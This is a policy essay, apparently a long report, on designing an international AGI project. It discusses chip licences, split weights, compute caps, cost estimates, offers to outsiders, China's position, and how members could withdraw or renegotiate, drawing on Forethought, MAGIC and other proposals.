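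Expiring licences can disable seized chips without military force, but they won't stop a host that can replace those chips with ordinary ones. Members therefore need some control over the supply of new chips. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the chip-making machines that only ASML produces, if the treaty let it do so without the board's approval. This would work slowly, since the host would keep the chips it already had.

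The other founders could respond faster by using the computers outside the United States. If Washington seized its half, six of the other eight founders could decrypt a stored copy of the AI, sign new licences and continue the project on their own territory. Washington would gain much less from the seizure because they would still have an AI of similar ability. This works only if they keep the copy up to date and have enough staff to run it.

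Countries outside the project can also restrain it. MacAskill and Hadshar note that they could threaten war or cut off essential chip-making equipment, but that such threats work less well against a consortium that is militarily stronger and contains the whole supply chain. Including every country important to the chip supply chain therefore helps members restrain one another, but leaves outsiders with less power to restrain the members.

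Member countries could use their armed forces as a last resort against a takeover of the project, but AI could remove that option too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if a country's military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems controls the country. Members that let the project's AI run their armies would have no independent force left to defend their votes.

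## Who would join, and what happens to those outside

Kill switches, split weights and voting rules matter only if governments agree to join a project. In the autumn of 2026, the American and Chinese governments and several AI companies took public positions on managing advanced AI. They discussed voluntary controls, outside inspectors, chip supplies and an emergency hotline, but none of the positions described below is a proposal to build AGI together. The closest thing to a joint project was a small European laboratory that leaves everyone else free to compete.

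### What members would give up

The United States would give up the most, because its companies lead the field and it could try to build AGI alone. Under Forethought's plan, it would let other governments vote on when to release a model, put half of the project's computers abroad and give its allies a switch to turn off the half in the United States.

An exclusive project would also end the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn most of their money from frontier models. One of them might win the contract to build the project's AI, but the project would own the result, and the other would have to compete with the project by selling weaker models. Google and Meta could still rely on advertising.

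The allies have few frontier developers to lose, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be committing their part of the chip supply, their best means of putting pressure on Washington. Forethought thinks they might have to use it to get the United States to join, and suggests they could threaten to withhold chips and chip-making machines or sell them to China. It also suggests that other countries could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or start an "Airbus for AGI". The most extreme options it lists are cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

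Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, and describes two situations in which the United States might decide whether to join. In one, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and they join mainly to share the cost. In the other, they expect an intelligence explosion, and other countries are so afraid of losing all their power that they are willing to make extreme threats. Forethought thinks the first situation is more likely to arise, but that a joint project is more likely in the second.

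The second situation may also be less favourable than it looks. If American leaders expected AGI to determine who runs the world, they would have more reason to keep it to themselves. Germany, Japan and South Korea also rely on American troops for defence, so a threat to cut off chip supplies could hurt them more than it hurt the United States.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (SI), his administration's name for AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" with China after the summit and said he would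 accept moderate safety regulations that did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", which is hard to reconcile with sharing it.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. They would continue to build AI separately.

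Talks with China have produced slightly more. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and had agreed to warn each other directly about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes.

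That agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. They would still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much a human must do.

The announced results include no limit on training and no shared development. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese firms rent abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China objected. Bessent presented the military agreement as separate from the AI race and said the United States must stay ahead in that race.

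China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but called for the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" seems to rule that out. The two countries would have to agree on which institution should govern AI before they could bargain over votes in it.

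### Other governments and the companies

Several of the countries that might join a project have asked for inspection instead. Twenty-two political leaders called for mandatory safety tests on 21 September and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) includes in its list the leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany, which are three of the nine founders in Forethought's plan. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

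The coalition Washington is building looks rather different from the one Forethought proposes. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and two Gulf monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Only five of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal signed. The Netherlands, home of ASML, did not.

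If the United States chose partners for their money, energy and chips, the project might include governments with little interest in limiting executive power, which would weaken Forethought's argument that democracies would restrain one another. The declaration is about supply chains, though, and its signatories have not agreed to pool their AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for cooperation among democracies and a slower pace of AI development. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* interprets the view of cooperation in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as mainly an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to keep autocracies out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination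 among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Competing companies could take all three steps without merging.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Her position is closer to Miotti's proposed worldwide ban than to a shared laboratory.

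Europe has gone furthest towards a pooled project. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory, on 2 December 2026. A consortium of states would own the laboratory, which would hire researchers, choose projects and allocate computing time. It plans to work on simulation, new learning methods and models of the physical world, but AGI is not its stated aim. Other states may join the consortium, and EFAI places no restrictions on outsiders.

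### How much money a project would need

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is about $2 billion a day, more than CERN's member states contribute in a year. The companies' total includes warehouses and computers for ordinary customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. But even a tenth of the total would be more than forty times CERN's annual budget.

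EFAI is smaller still. Libnanews puts the resources for EFAI's first phase at more than €1 billion, much of it in computing time and engineering help rather than cash. The seven governments are considering adding 100 million hours of chip time a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously. A laboratory of this size can do useful research, including on safety, but it can't overtake companies that own hundreds of thousands of chips.

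The cost of leading would be much higher. Forethought forecasts that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the project it proposes is meant to fund larger runs than companies would. It accepts that governments might struggle to put even $1 trillion into one project. Belfield gives a lower estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars in total for the data centre needed for the largest run possible in 2030.

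Forethought would reserve 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, which apparently pay nothing for them, so the owners of the other 90% would cover the whole cost. If the project cost $1 trillion and investors paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $580 billion, the other eight founders $170 billion between them, and later investors the remaining $250 billion or so. If those eight split their $170 billion in proportion to the size of their economies, Britain would pay about $30 billion, a large sum for a country that could be outvoted on most decisions.

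A pooled project has to outspend its competitors, but an exclusive project can do without much of this money if its ban on outsiders works. A billion dollars would rent 500 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, that would be enough for 1.8×10^27 FLOP, or 1,800 times MAGIC's proposed cap. A consortium with CERN's budget could therefore lead the world if everyone else obeyed that cap. The weaker the ban, the more the project has to spend to stay ahead of people who break it.

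### What each cap would forbid

MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP and Forethought's of 10^27 would affect different people. The table applies both caps to well-known models, using Epoch AI's estimates for all except Apertus, a model from Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre. Apertus has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Apertus took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP.

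| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^24 | Compared with 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3×10^23 | 0.3 times | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 3.4×10^24 | 3.4 times | 0.3% |
| Apertus | Swiss universities, 2025 | 6.3×10^24 | 6 times | 0.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2×10^25 | 20 times | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 4×10^25 | 40 times | 4% |
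| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | 5×10^26 | 500 times | 50% |

The lower cap would have forbidden every model in the table except GPT-3. The higher cap would have allowed them all.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training would stop companies from building new general-purpose models at the level their customers already use. Even a cap ten times higher would have stopped developers in several countries, since Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would affect only the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, and it would probably affect them now. Epoch AI has found that the largest runs grow four to five times each year, and at that rate a developer would have passed 10^27 FLOP by 2026.

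Most university researchers train models with far less than 10^24 FLOP and could continue under either cap. The lower cap would mainly harm public projects that try to give universities a model of their own, such as Apertus. It would also make EFAI's computers much less useful. On chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, a single run would reach 10^24 FLOP after about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the chip time the seven governments may provide in a year. They could divide the rest among hundreds of smaller experiments, but not use it to train one large model.

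DeepSeek-V3, Apertus and Llama 3.1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training would prevent new ones of this size, and researchers outside the project would gradually lose the ability to study anything close to its AI. This would seriously harm safety research, because outsiders need a model's weights for much of their work on how it reasons. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* predicts that research outside the consortium would concentrate on basic problems such as interpreting models and proving limits on their behaviour. Some versions of its plan include a "compute bank" that would provide computing power remotely, but researchers would then depend on the consortium for the equipment to check its claims.

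A ban on training also wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so the rule must specify how further training counts toward the cap. DeepSeek created R1, a much better reasoner, by training V3 further with a small fraction of the original computation. If the count restarts at zero each time, someone could take an old model that exceeds the cap and keep improving it legally in small steps. If the count includes the original run, any further training of Llama 3.1 becomes illegal, even by a student who wants to make it safer. The second rule fits the purpose of a cap better, but it would need an exemption for safety research.

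### How better algorithms erode a cap

If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that once took *r* times the cap will fit under it after

*t* = ln *r* / ln *g* years.

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the compute MAGIC's cap allows. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (*g* = 3), a developer could train a model as capable as GPT-4 within the cap after 2.7 years, or after 1.7 years if it falls sixfold (*g* = 6). The threefold rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models and to the tenfold fall in cost every two years that Ho and colleagues cite.

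Efficiency gains would take longer to make up for the thousandfold difference between the two caps. It would take 6.3 years at the threefold rate, or 3.9 years at the sixfold rate, for 10^24 FLOP to achieve what 10^27 FLOP does now. Forethought's higher cap would therefore let outsiders reach a given capability several years earlier than MAGIC's would.

These rates might overstate progress under a ban. Developers often find better methods by testing them in very large models, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. If the project alone could do either, algorithms outside it would improve more slowly unless its methods leaked. On the other hand, a cap on training doesn't limit the computation a model uses to answer questions, so a developer that can't train a larger model can let a smaller one work on each question for longer.

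MAGIC would respond by lowering the cap. To keep the most capable legal model at the same level, it would have to divide the cap by 3 or 6 every year. The next table shows how far a cap of 10^24 would fall, and what it would cost to reach the cap using chips that perform 10^15 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour.

| Years after the ban starts | Cap if *g* is 3 | Cost of reaching it | Cap if *g* is 6 | Cost of reaching it |
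|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | $560,000 | 10^24 | $560,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 | $185,000 | 1.7×10^23 | $93,000 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 | $21,000 | 4.6×10^21 | $2,600 |
| 5 | 4.1×10^21 | $2,300 | 1.3×10^20 | $71 |

At first, the inspectors would watch companies and a few public laboratories. After three years at the slower rate, a small research group with $21,000 could break the law. After five years at the faster rate, an individual with a credit card could break it too. Chips will probably also become cheaper, which would bring these dates forward.

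Forethought's cap would reach small developers later. If the project lowered it threefold a year, the cap would take about four and a half years to fall below the computation that the Swiss universities used to train Apertus. However, it would allow more capable models at first, so it would protect less if a model trained with under 10^27 FLOP turned out to be dangerous.

A rule that applies to a single rented chip requires surveillance of ordinary computing, which would give far more people a reason to resist it. The project could instead test what small models can do and lower the cap only when it found a specific danger, rather than on a schedule. It could also let the cap become less effective over time and use that time to improve defences against the misuse of small models. Neither approach is safe if a small model can cause a catastrophe that nobody can defend against, but lowering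 the cap on a schedule would probably fail then too.

### What outsiders are offered

An exclusive project asks most of the world to give up frontier AI that most countries could not have built anyway. This makes the bargain easier for Kenya than for China. The main designs offer different rewards and penalties:

| Design | If a country accepts the limit | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Scientific discoveries and, later, a share of the profits | No advanced chips, chip designs or equipment to make them |
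| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to import advanced chips | No imports of advanced chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | Access to some models, AI trade, a share of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty | Loss of all AI-related trade |
| European CERN for AI | Nothing to accept; some countries could become members | No penalty |

Forethought's offer is the most generous of these, but the profit shares are small. If about 195 countries qualified for the reserved 10%, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity and Kenya 0.06%. On a profit of $1 trillion a year, India would get about $9 billion, or $6 per person, and Kenya would get $600 million, or roughly $10 per person. The United States would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, though it would have paid for its shares. These payments would help a poor country's budget but would not replace the wages of workers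 who lost their jobs to AI.

Access to AI could be worth much more than the dividends. A country that can buy good medical advice or engineering cheaply may gain more than the company that sells it. But the organisation would choose which models to sell and could raise their prices or withdraw them.

The promise to respect other countries' sovereignty is the most important part of the offer, and the hardest to enforce. Outsiders would stop frontier training now in exchange for good behaviour after the project had AGI. If it then broke its promise, they might have no way to respond. The promise in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* to distribute profits fairly has the same weakness. The paper cites the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement as a precedent for sharing benefits, because it let developing countries obtain and produce life-saving medicines. But TRIPS also required most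 of those countries to protect drug patents, and after signing they had to campaign for years before a 2001 declaration confirmed their right to override patents in a health emergency.

The project could make its offer more credible by delivering part of it early. It could put some of its computers in countries outside the coalition, give those countries copies of useful models that it can't later disable, and pay dividends into funds that members don't control.

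The ban on "AI-related trade" is a severe penalty with a vague scope. It might cover chips and software today, but almost everything a modern economy produces once AI designs the products and runs the factories. A country would also lose its good standing for "other aggressive action" against a member, which could include a trade dispute or a border clash. Members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether an outsider was in good standing, and the draft treaty provides no appeal. Under some readings of the voting rules, the United States could pass major decisions alone, including a worldwide trade ban on a rival.

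An independent panel should decide whether a country has broken the training limit, and the treaty should list the goods a ban would cover. Penalties that grow with the offence would work better than immediate expulsion from all AI trade, because a country that has already been expelled has no further reason to comply.

The main penalty may already be losing its force against China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to develop its own supply. He thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, a ban would still hurt, but the threat weakens with every year China spends replacing foreign chips.

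### If China stays out

A project without China could worsen the race that its founders want to end. China would see its main rival combine the money, researchers and chips of nine countries to reach AGI first, and would have strong reasons to speed up, steal the project's model weights or build its own coalition. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and tested its own bomb three years later. The project's founders would also find it hard to pause, because China would keep catching up while they waited.

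Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, but it still proposes asking China to stop frontier training while the coalition trains models up to ten times larger than companies would have attempted. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a demand to surrender.

Supporters can reply that the race already exists. The United States restricts China's access to chips, and Trump talks about AI as a contest with one winner. Without an international project, American companies would continue to race China and one another. A coalition would at least end the competition among its own members, and its combined resources might give it a long enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. Waiting for China could also prevent any project from starting, since the two governments can't yet agree on a written rule about weapons.

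The reply is convincing about who starts the race, but less convincing that the project would end it. Suppose the coalition is twelve months ahead and China continues at full speed. The coalition can pause for twelve months in total before it loses its lead, for example in three pauses of four months. It has less time if China catches up faster by stealing methods or copying released models. Even a longer lead would therefore allow only a limited number of pauses, and trying to extend it gives China another reason to hurry.

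The two sides could remove this limit without China joining the project. They could build AI separately and accept the same verified ceiling on training runs, with inspectors from each side checking the other's largest data centres. They would not have to share weights or secret methods, which would avoid the worst security problem of a joint project. Unlike Forethought's limit, the ceiling would have to apply to the coalition too. It would also be harder to negotiate than the September hotline, because inspectors can learn a good deal about a rival's chips and methods while looking for violations.

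The timing of an offer to China would affect how likely China is to accept it. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the last of five phases, after an American-led partnership has absorbed the remaining allied projects. By then, China would be negotiating with a single bloc that had already secured its lead. If the coalition made an offer before starting its larger training runs, the founders would lose some of their advantage, but China could still believe that accepting would slow both sides.

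## How members could leave and how the arrangement could end

A government deciding whether to join an AGI project will want to know how it could get out again. An exit from the arrangement can mean any of these:

- **Withdrawal:** one member leaves and the others carry on.
- **Expiry or renegotiation:** the treaty lapses, or its members replace the terms.
- **Lifting the ban:** outsiders regain the right to train AI above the project's threshold.

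A member could leave, the members could agree on new terms, the project could lose its monopoly, or the arrangement could end. Each can happen without the others. Intelsat's members, for example, agreed on new terms in 1971, but its near-monopoly lasted into the 1980s. Treaties usually cover only withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews arms-control and environmental treaties and finds none with specific criteria for ending the treaty.

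### What happened when states left

Departures from CERN have done little harm to the countries that left or to those that stayed. Yugoslavia, a founding member, left in 1961 because of the cost. Spain joined that year, left in 1969 and returned in 1983. Austria announced in May 2009 that it would leave, but reversed the decision within two weeks. Serbia and Slovenia, once parts of Yugoslavia, became members in 2019 and 2025. The laboratory kept working throughout, and no departing state could take an accelerator with it or use what its physicists had learned to threaten the others.

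North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was far more dangerous. In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that Article X requires, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States promised it fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, claiming it owed only one more day's notice. It said it had extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that inspectors had kept under seal, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

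The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI, Aaron Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left, but concede that the sanctions did not stop the programme. Finke notes that many members still do not recognise the withdrawal, and that no other state has used Article X.

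Iran may be the next to try to leave the NPT. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September 2026, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In mid-November a senior member of parliament still called withdrawal a national demand (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)). The lawmakers' reasons include attacks on nuclear sites and the alleged use of inspections for espionage, and they wrote that "accepting maximum supervision has brought not the slightest security" (Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*).

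These are partisan accounts, but AI inspectors could face the same complaint, because a register of a country's data centres could also be used to choose targets. A member that accepts inspection will probably want the other members to promise not to attack the sites the inspectors find.

One departure can also end a treaty for everybody. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed for all five at the end of 1936. The following year, Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history. An American withdrawal would probably also end Forethought's project, which would lose its largest investor and half its computers. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Paris climate agreement in 2020. It rejoined the Paris agreement in 2021 and gave notice again in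 2025. That agreement survived because its other members could carry on without American help.

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) would determine whether a member could leave. Under the convention, a member could withdraw only if all the parties consented, the parties had intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a treaty for an interim AGI project implies that right. The missing clause would mostly help a member strong enough to leave without establishing a legal right to do so.

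### Renegotiating before or after AGI

Forethought's interim treaty gives members until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first, to replace it. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have only two years. In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar give a sensible reason for waiting: people will design better institutions once they have thought longer about the problem and have advanced AI to help them.

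The draft doesn't say what happens if the members miss the deadline. Intelsat's permanent terms took effect about three years after their target date, and the interim terms stayed in force until then. If the AGI project's interim terms also continued past the deadline, whoever benefited from them would have a reason to prolong the talks.

MacAskill has also proposed a much earlier negotiation. Under *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), it would work as follows:

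1. Governments agree in advance on a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators would serve as guidelines, and a panel of experts would make the decision.
2. The United States promises to pause frontier AI development for one month when the panel declares that AI has crossed the threshold.
3. During that month it hosts a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not steal model weights or commit similar aggression.
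4. The delegates draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital beings.

The threshold has to come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI to help with the drafting. It also has to come before one country has far more power than the rest, while threats to withhold essential equipment still work. This second requirement counts against MacAskill's own treaty, which could postpone the main negotiation until five years after AGI. At the slower rate considered earlier, AI would become four times as efficient each year, or about 1,000 times as efficient over those five years.

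A month is short for so much work. The San Francisco conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, although the great powers had agreed on much of the text the year before. MacAskill expects governments to do much of the drafting in advance, and says the convention could be extended. He also assumes that the United States would be more than a month ahead of its rivals. A reader objected that an intelligence explosion might never come, and that governments might neglect the dangers of gradual progress while they waited for it.

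MacAskill considers the objection that the treaties "will not have teeth" because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that the United States might choose to honour them, or that the convention could include guarantees, such as an agreement to continue AI development through an international collaboration. The first reply relies on goodwill, and the second is better only if other members physically control part of the project before the talks end.

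Members of Forethought's project would not be equals even at the start, since the United States would have most of the votes. What matters in a renegotiation is how well each side would do if the talks failed. Suppose that a deal is worth 100 to the United States and its eight partners together, and that the two sides split equally whatever cooperation adds:

| When they negotiate | US without a deal | Partners without a deal | US share of the deal | Partners' share |
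|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| After AGI, if the US can take over the project | 90 | 2 | 94 | 6 |

The figures are invented, but they show why a promise to renegotiate can become worthless even if nobody breaks it. The partners would still take part in the negotiations and might still have the same votes.

The partners would do better if progress were slow, because advanced AI would still need new chips and the chip factories would still need Dutch machines. A partner that hosted working data centres and held part of the off-switch would also have bargaining power. Since nobody knows how fast progress will be, the safest course is to hold the main negotiation when MacAskill's earlier threshold is reached and leave only revisions for later. The founders could also write a falling American share into the first treaty, so that partners would not have to win it after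 AGI.

### When outsiders could train again

Scher and colleagues would first ban training above 10^24 FLOP and leave the joint project until later. The United States and China would lead the coalition imposing the ban. They suggest that the coalition might lift the restrictions after researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI. Another condition might be a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

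MAGIC would start its laboratory and its monopoly at the same time, whereas under this proposal the laboratory would come only after a long halt. Waiting is safer if researchers can learn how to align AI without training larger models. But if they need larger models for that, the halt could prevent the progress required to end it.

Finke assumes that everyone outside the global project would remain under the original limits. If so, creating the project would end the halt only for the project itself, giving it a monopoly. Lifting the limits on outsiders would require a separate rule.

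Finke compares seven ways to decide when to raise a limit on training. He judges each by whether it tracks the real danger even when companies try to game it, whether it leaves governments free to change course, whether everyone can tell that the condition for raising the limit has been met, and whether similar rules have worked before.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
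|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
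| A condition that members specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

He suggests ranking the standards in the order of the columns, with accuracy first. If "high" earns three points, "medium" two and "low" one, and the standards have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, progress in preparedness scores 23. A global project scores 18, ahead only of extraordinary events, which score 17. Other weights would change the order, but a global project would still do poorly on two of the four standards.

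Finke warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single signatory. Few governments would want to create such a body, so the condition for lifting the limits might never be met. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing. The high rating for verifiability also seems too high, because anyone can see whether a project exists, but members could keep arguing about whether it is cautious enough.

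Preparedness is difficult to measure too. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, but nobody found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the private test would have raised the limit too soon. One that relied on counting incidents could raise it too late, because someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents deliberately.

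Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would spend that time working out conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Deadlock would allow training to resume under Finke's plan but keep the ban in place under Scher and colleagues'. Under Finke's, a government that wanted to resume training could refuse every proposal and then refuse the extension. Scher and colleagues' agreement would be permanent, and changing its main provisions would require consensus on an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could then keep the ban in place indefinitely, whatever the scientists had found.

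If the members of an exclusive project failed to renew the treaty, a better default would be for the limit on training to remain and the project's exemption from it to expire. The project would then have to stop training above the threshold like everyone else, so the members that gained most from the monopoly would have the strongest reason to negotiate. This would require inspectors who do not work for the project, and it would fail if the host country ignored them.

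### What a departing member takes with it

Suppose Japan leaves Forethought's project two years after AGI because it objects to how the others use the models.

If the treaty gives a departing member such as Japan a usable copy of the weights, the project immediately loses its monopoly. Japan can then improve the model on its own, which gives the remaining members a reason to hurry. The copy is also another target for thieves, and the next unhappy member will ask for the same terms.

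A rule that members leave with nothing would bind the weak members but hardly affect the strongest. If Japan left under this rule, it would lose its right to buy the most advanced chips and still face the ban on large training runs. The other members would lose Japan's money, but they would also be rid of a difficult critic. Japan would keep some influence because its companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that advanced chip factories need, but New Zealand has no such advantage. The United States would keep the data centres on its soil whatever the treaty required.

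Scher and colleagues propose strict terms for leaving. A departing state would give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips. The agreement would forbid groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Even after leaving, the state could face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms follow from the belief that any such attempt endangers everyone, but they leave members with little protection against a coalition that abuses its power.

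Several terms fall between the two extremes:

- **A refund.** In a $1 trillion project, Japan's stake would have cost roughly $35 billion. Returning the money is safe, but Japan could not spend it on frontier chips.
- **A frozen copy.** Japan could keep running the latest model, unchanged, on sealed chips, so its hospitals and companies would not lose their AI overnight. But if the project has to renew the chips' licences, it can still switch the model off, and if it doesn't, the licences no longer guard against a seizure.
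- **National computing capacity.** Each member could keep a reserve of chips outside the project. It would use them for smaller models while it belonged, and for its own frontier training if it left.

The chip reserve does the most to make the right to leave usable in practice. For example, each founder might keep 100,000 chips, again each performing 10^15 operations a second, and the project's best model might have taken 10^28 FLOP to train.

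| Founders that leave together | Chips | Time to train a model of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100,000 | 3.2 years |
| Three | 300,000 | 13 months |
| Five | 500,000 | 7.6 months |

One government that left could not restart the race quickly, but five together could build a serious rival in less than a year. The project's leaders could therefore tolerate losing one partner, but would have to worry about losing most of them. Better algorithms would shorten these times, so members would have to review the size of the reserve. They would also have to limit the American reserve, which would be difficult because American companies already own so many chips.

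The reserve is useless if the ban and its trade penalty still apply to former members. The treaty could instead let them train models under the same inspections, up to the size of those the project had already tested. Japan could then catch up with the project's past work but not overtake it. Scher and colleagues would probably still object, since a second developer could make a mistake that the first had avoided.

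Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving, about the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Scher and colleagues want a year, which gives inspectors time to remove chips but would be far too long for a member trying to escape a project in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A departing member should keep its votes, its inspectors and its part of the off-switch until the last day of the notice period. Otherwise the other members could use that period to take the decision that prompted it to leave.
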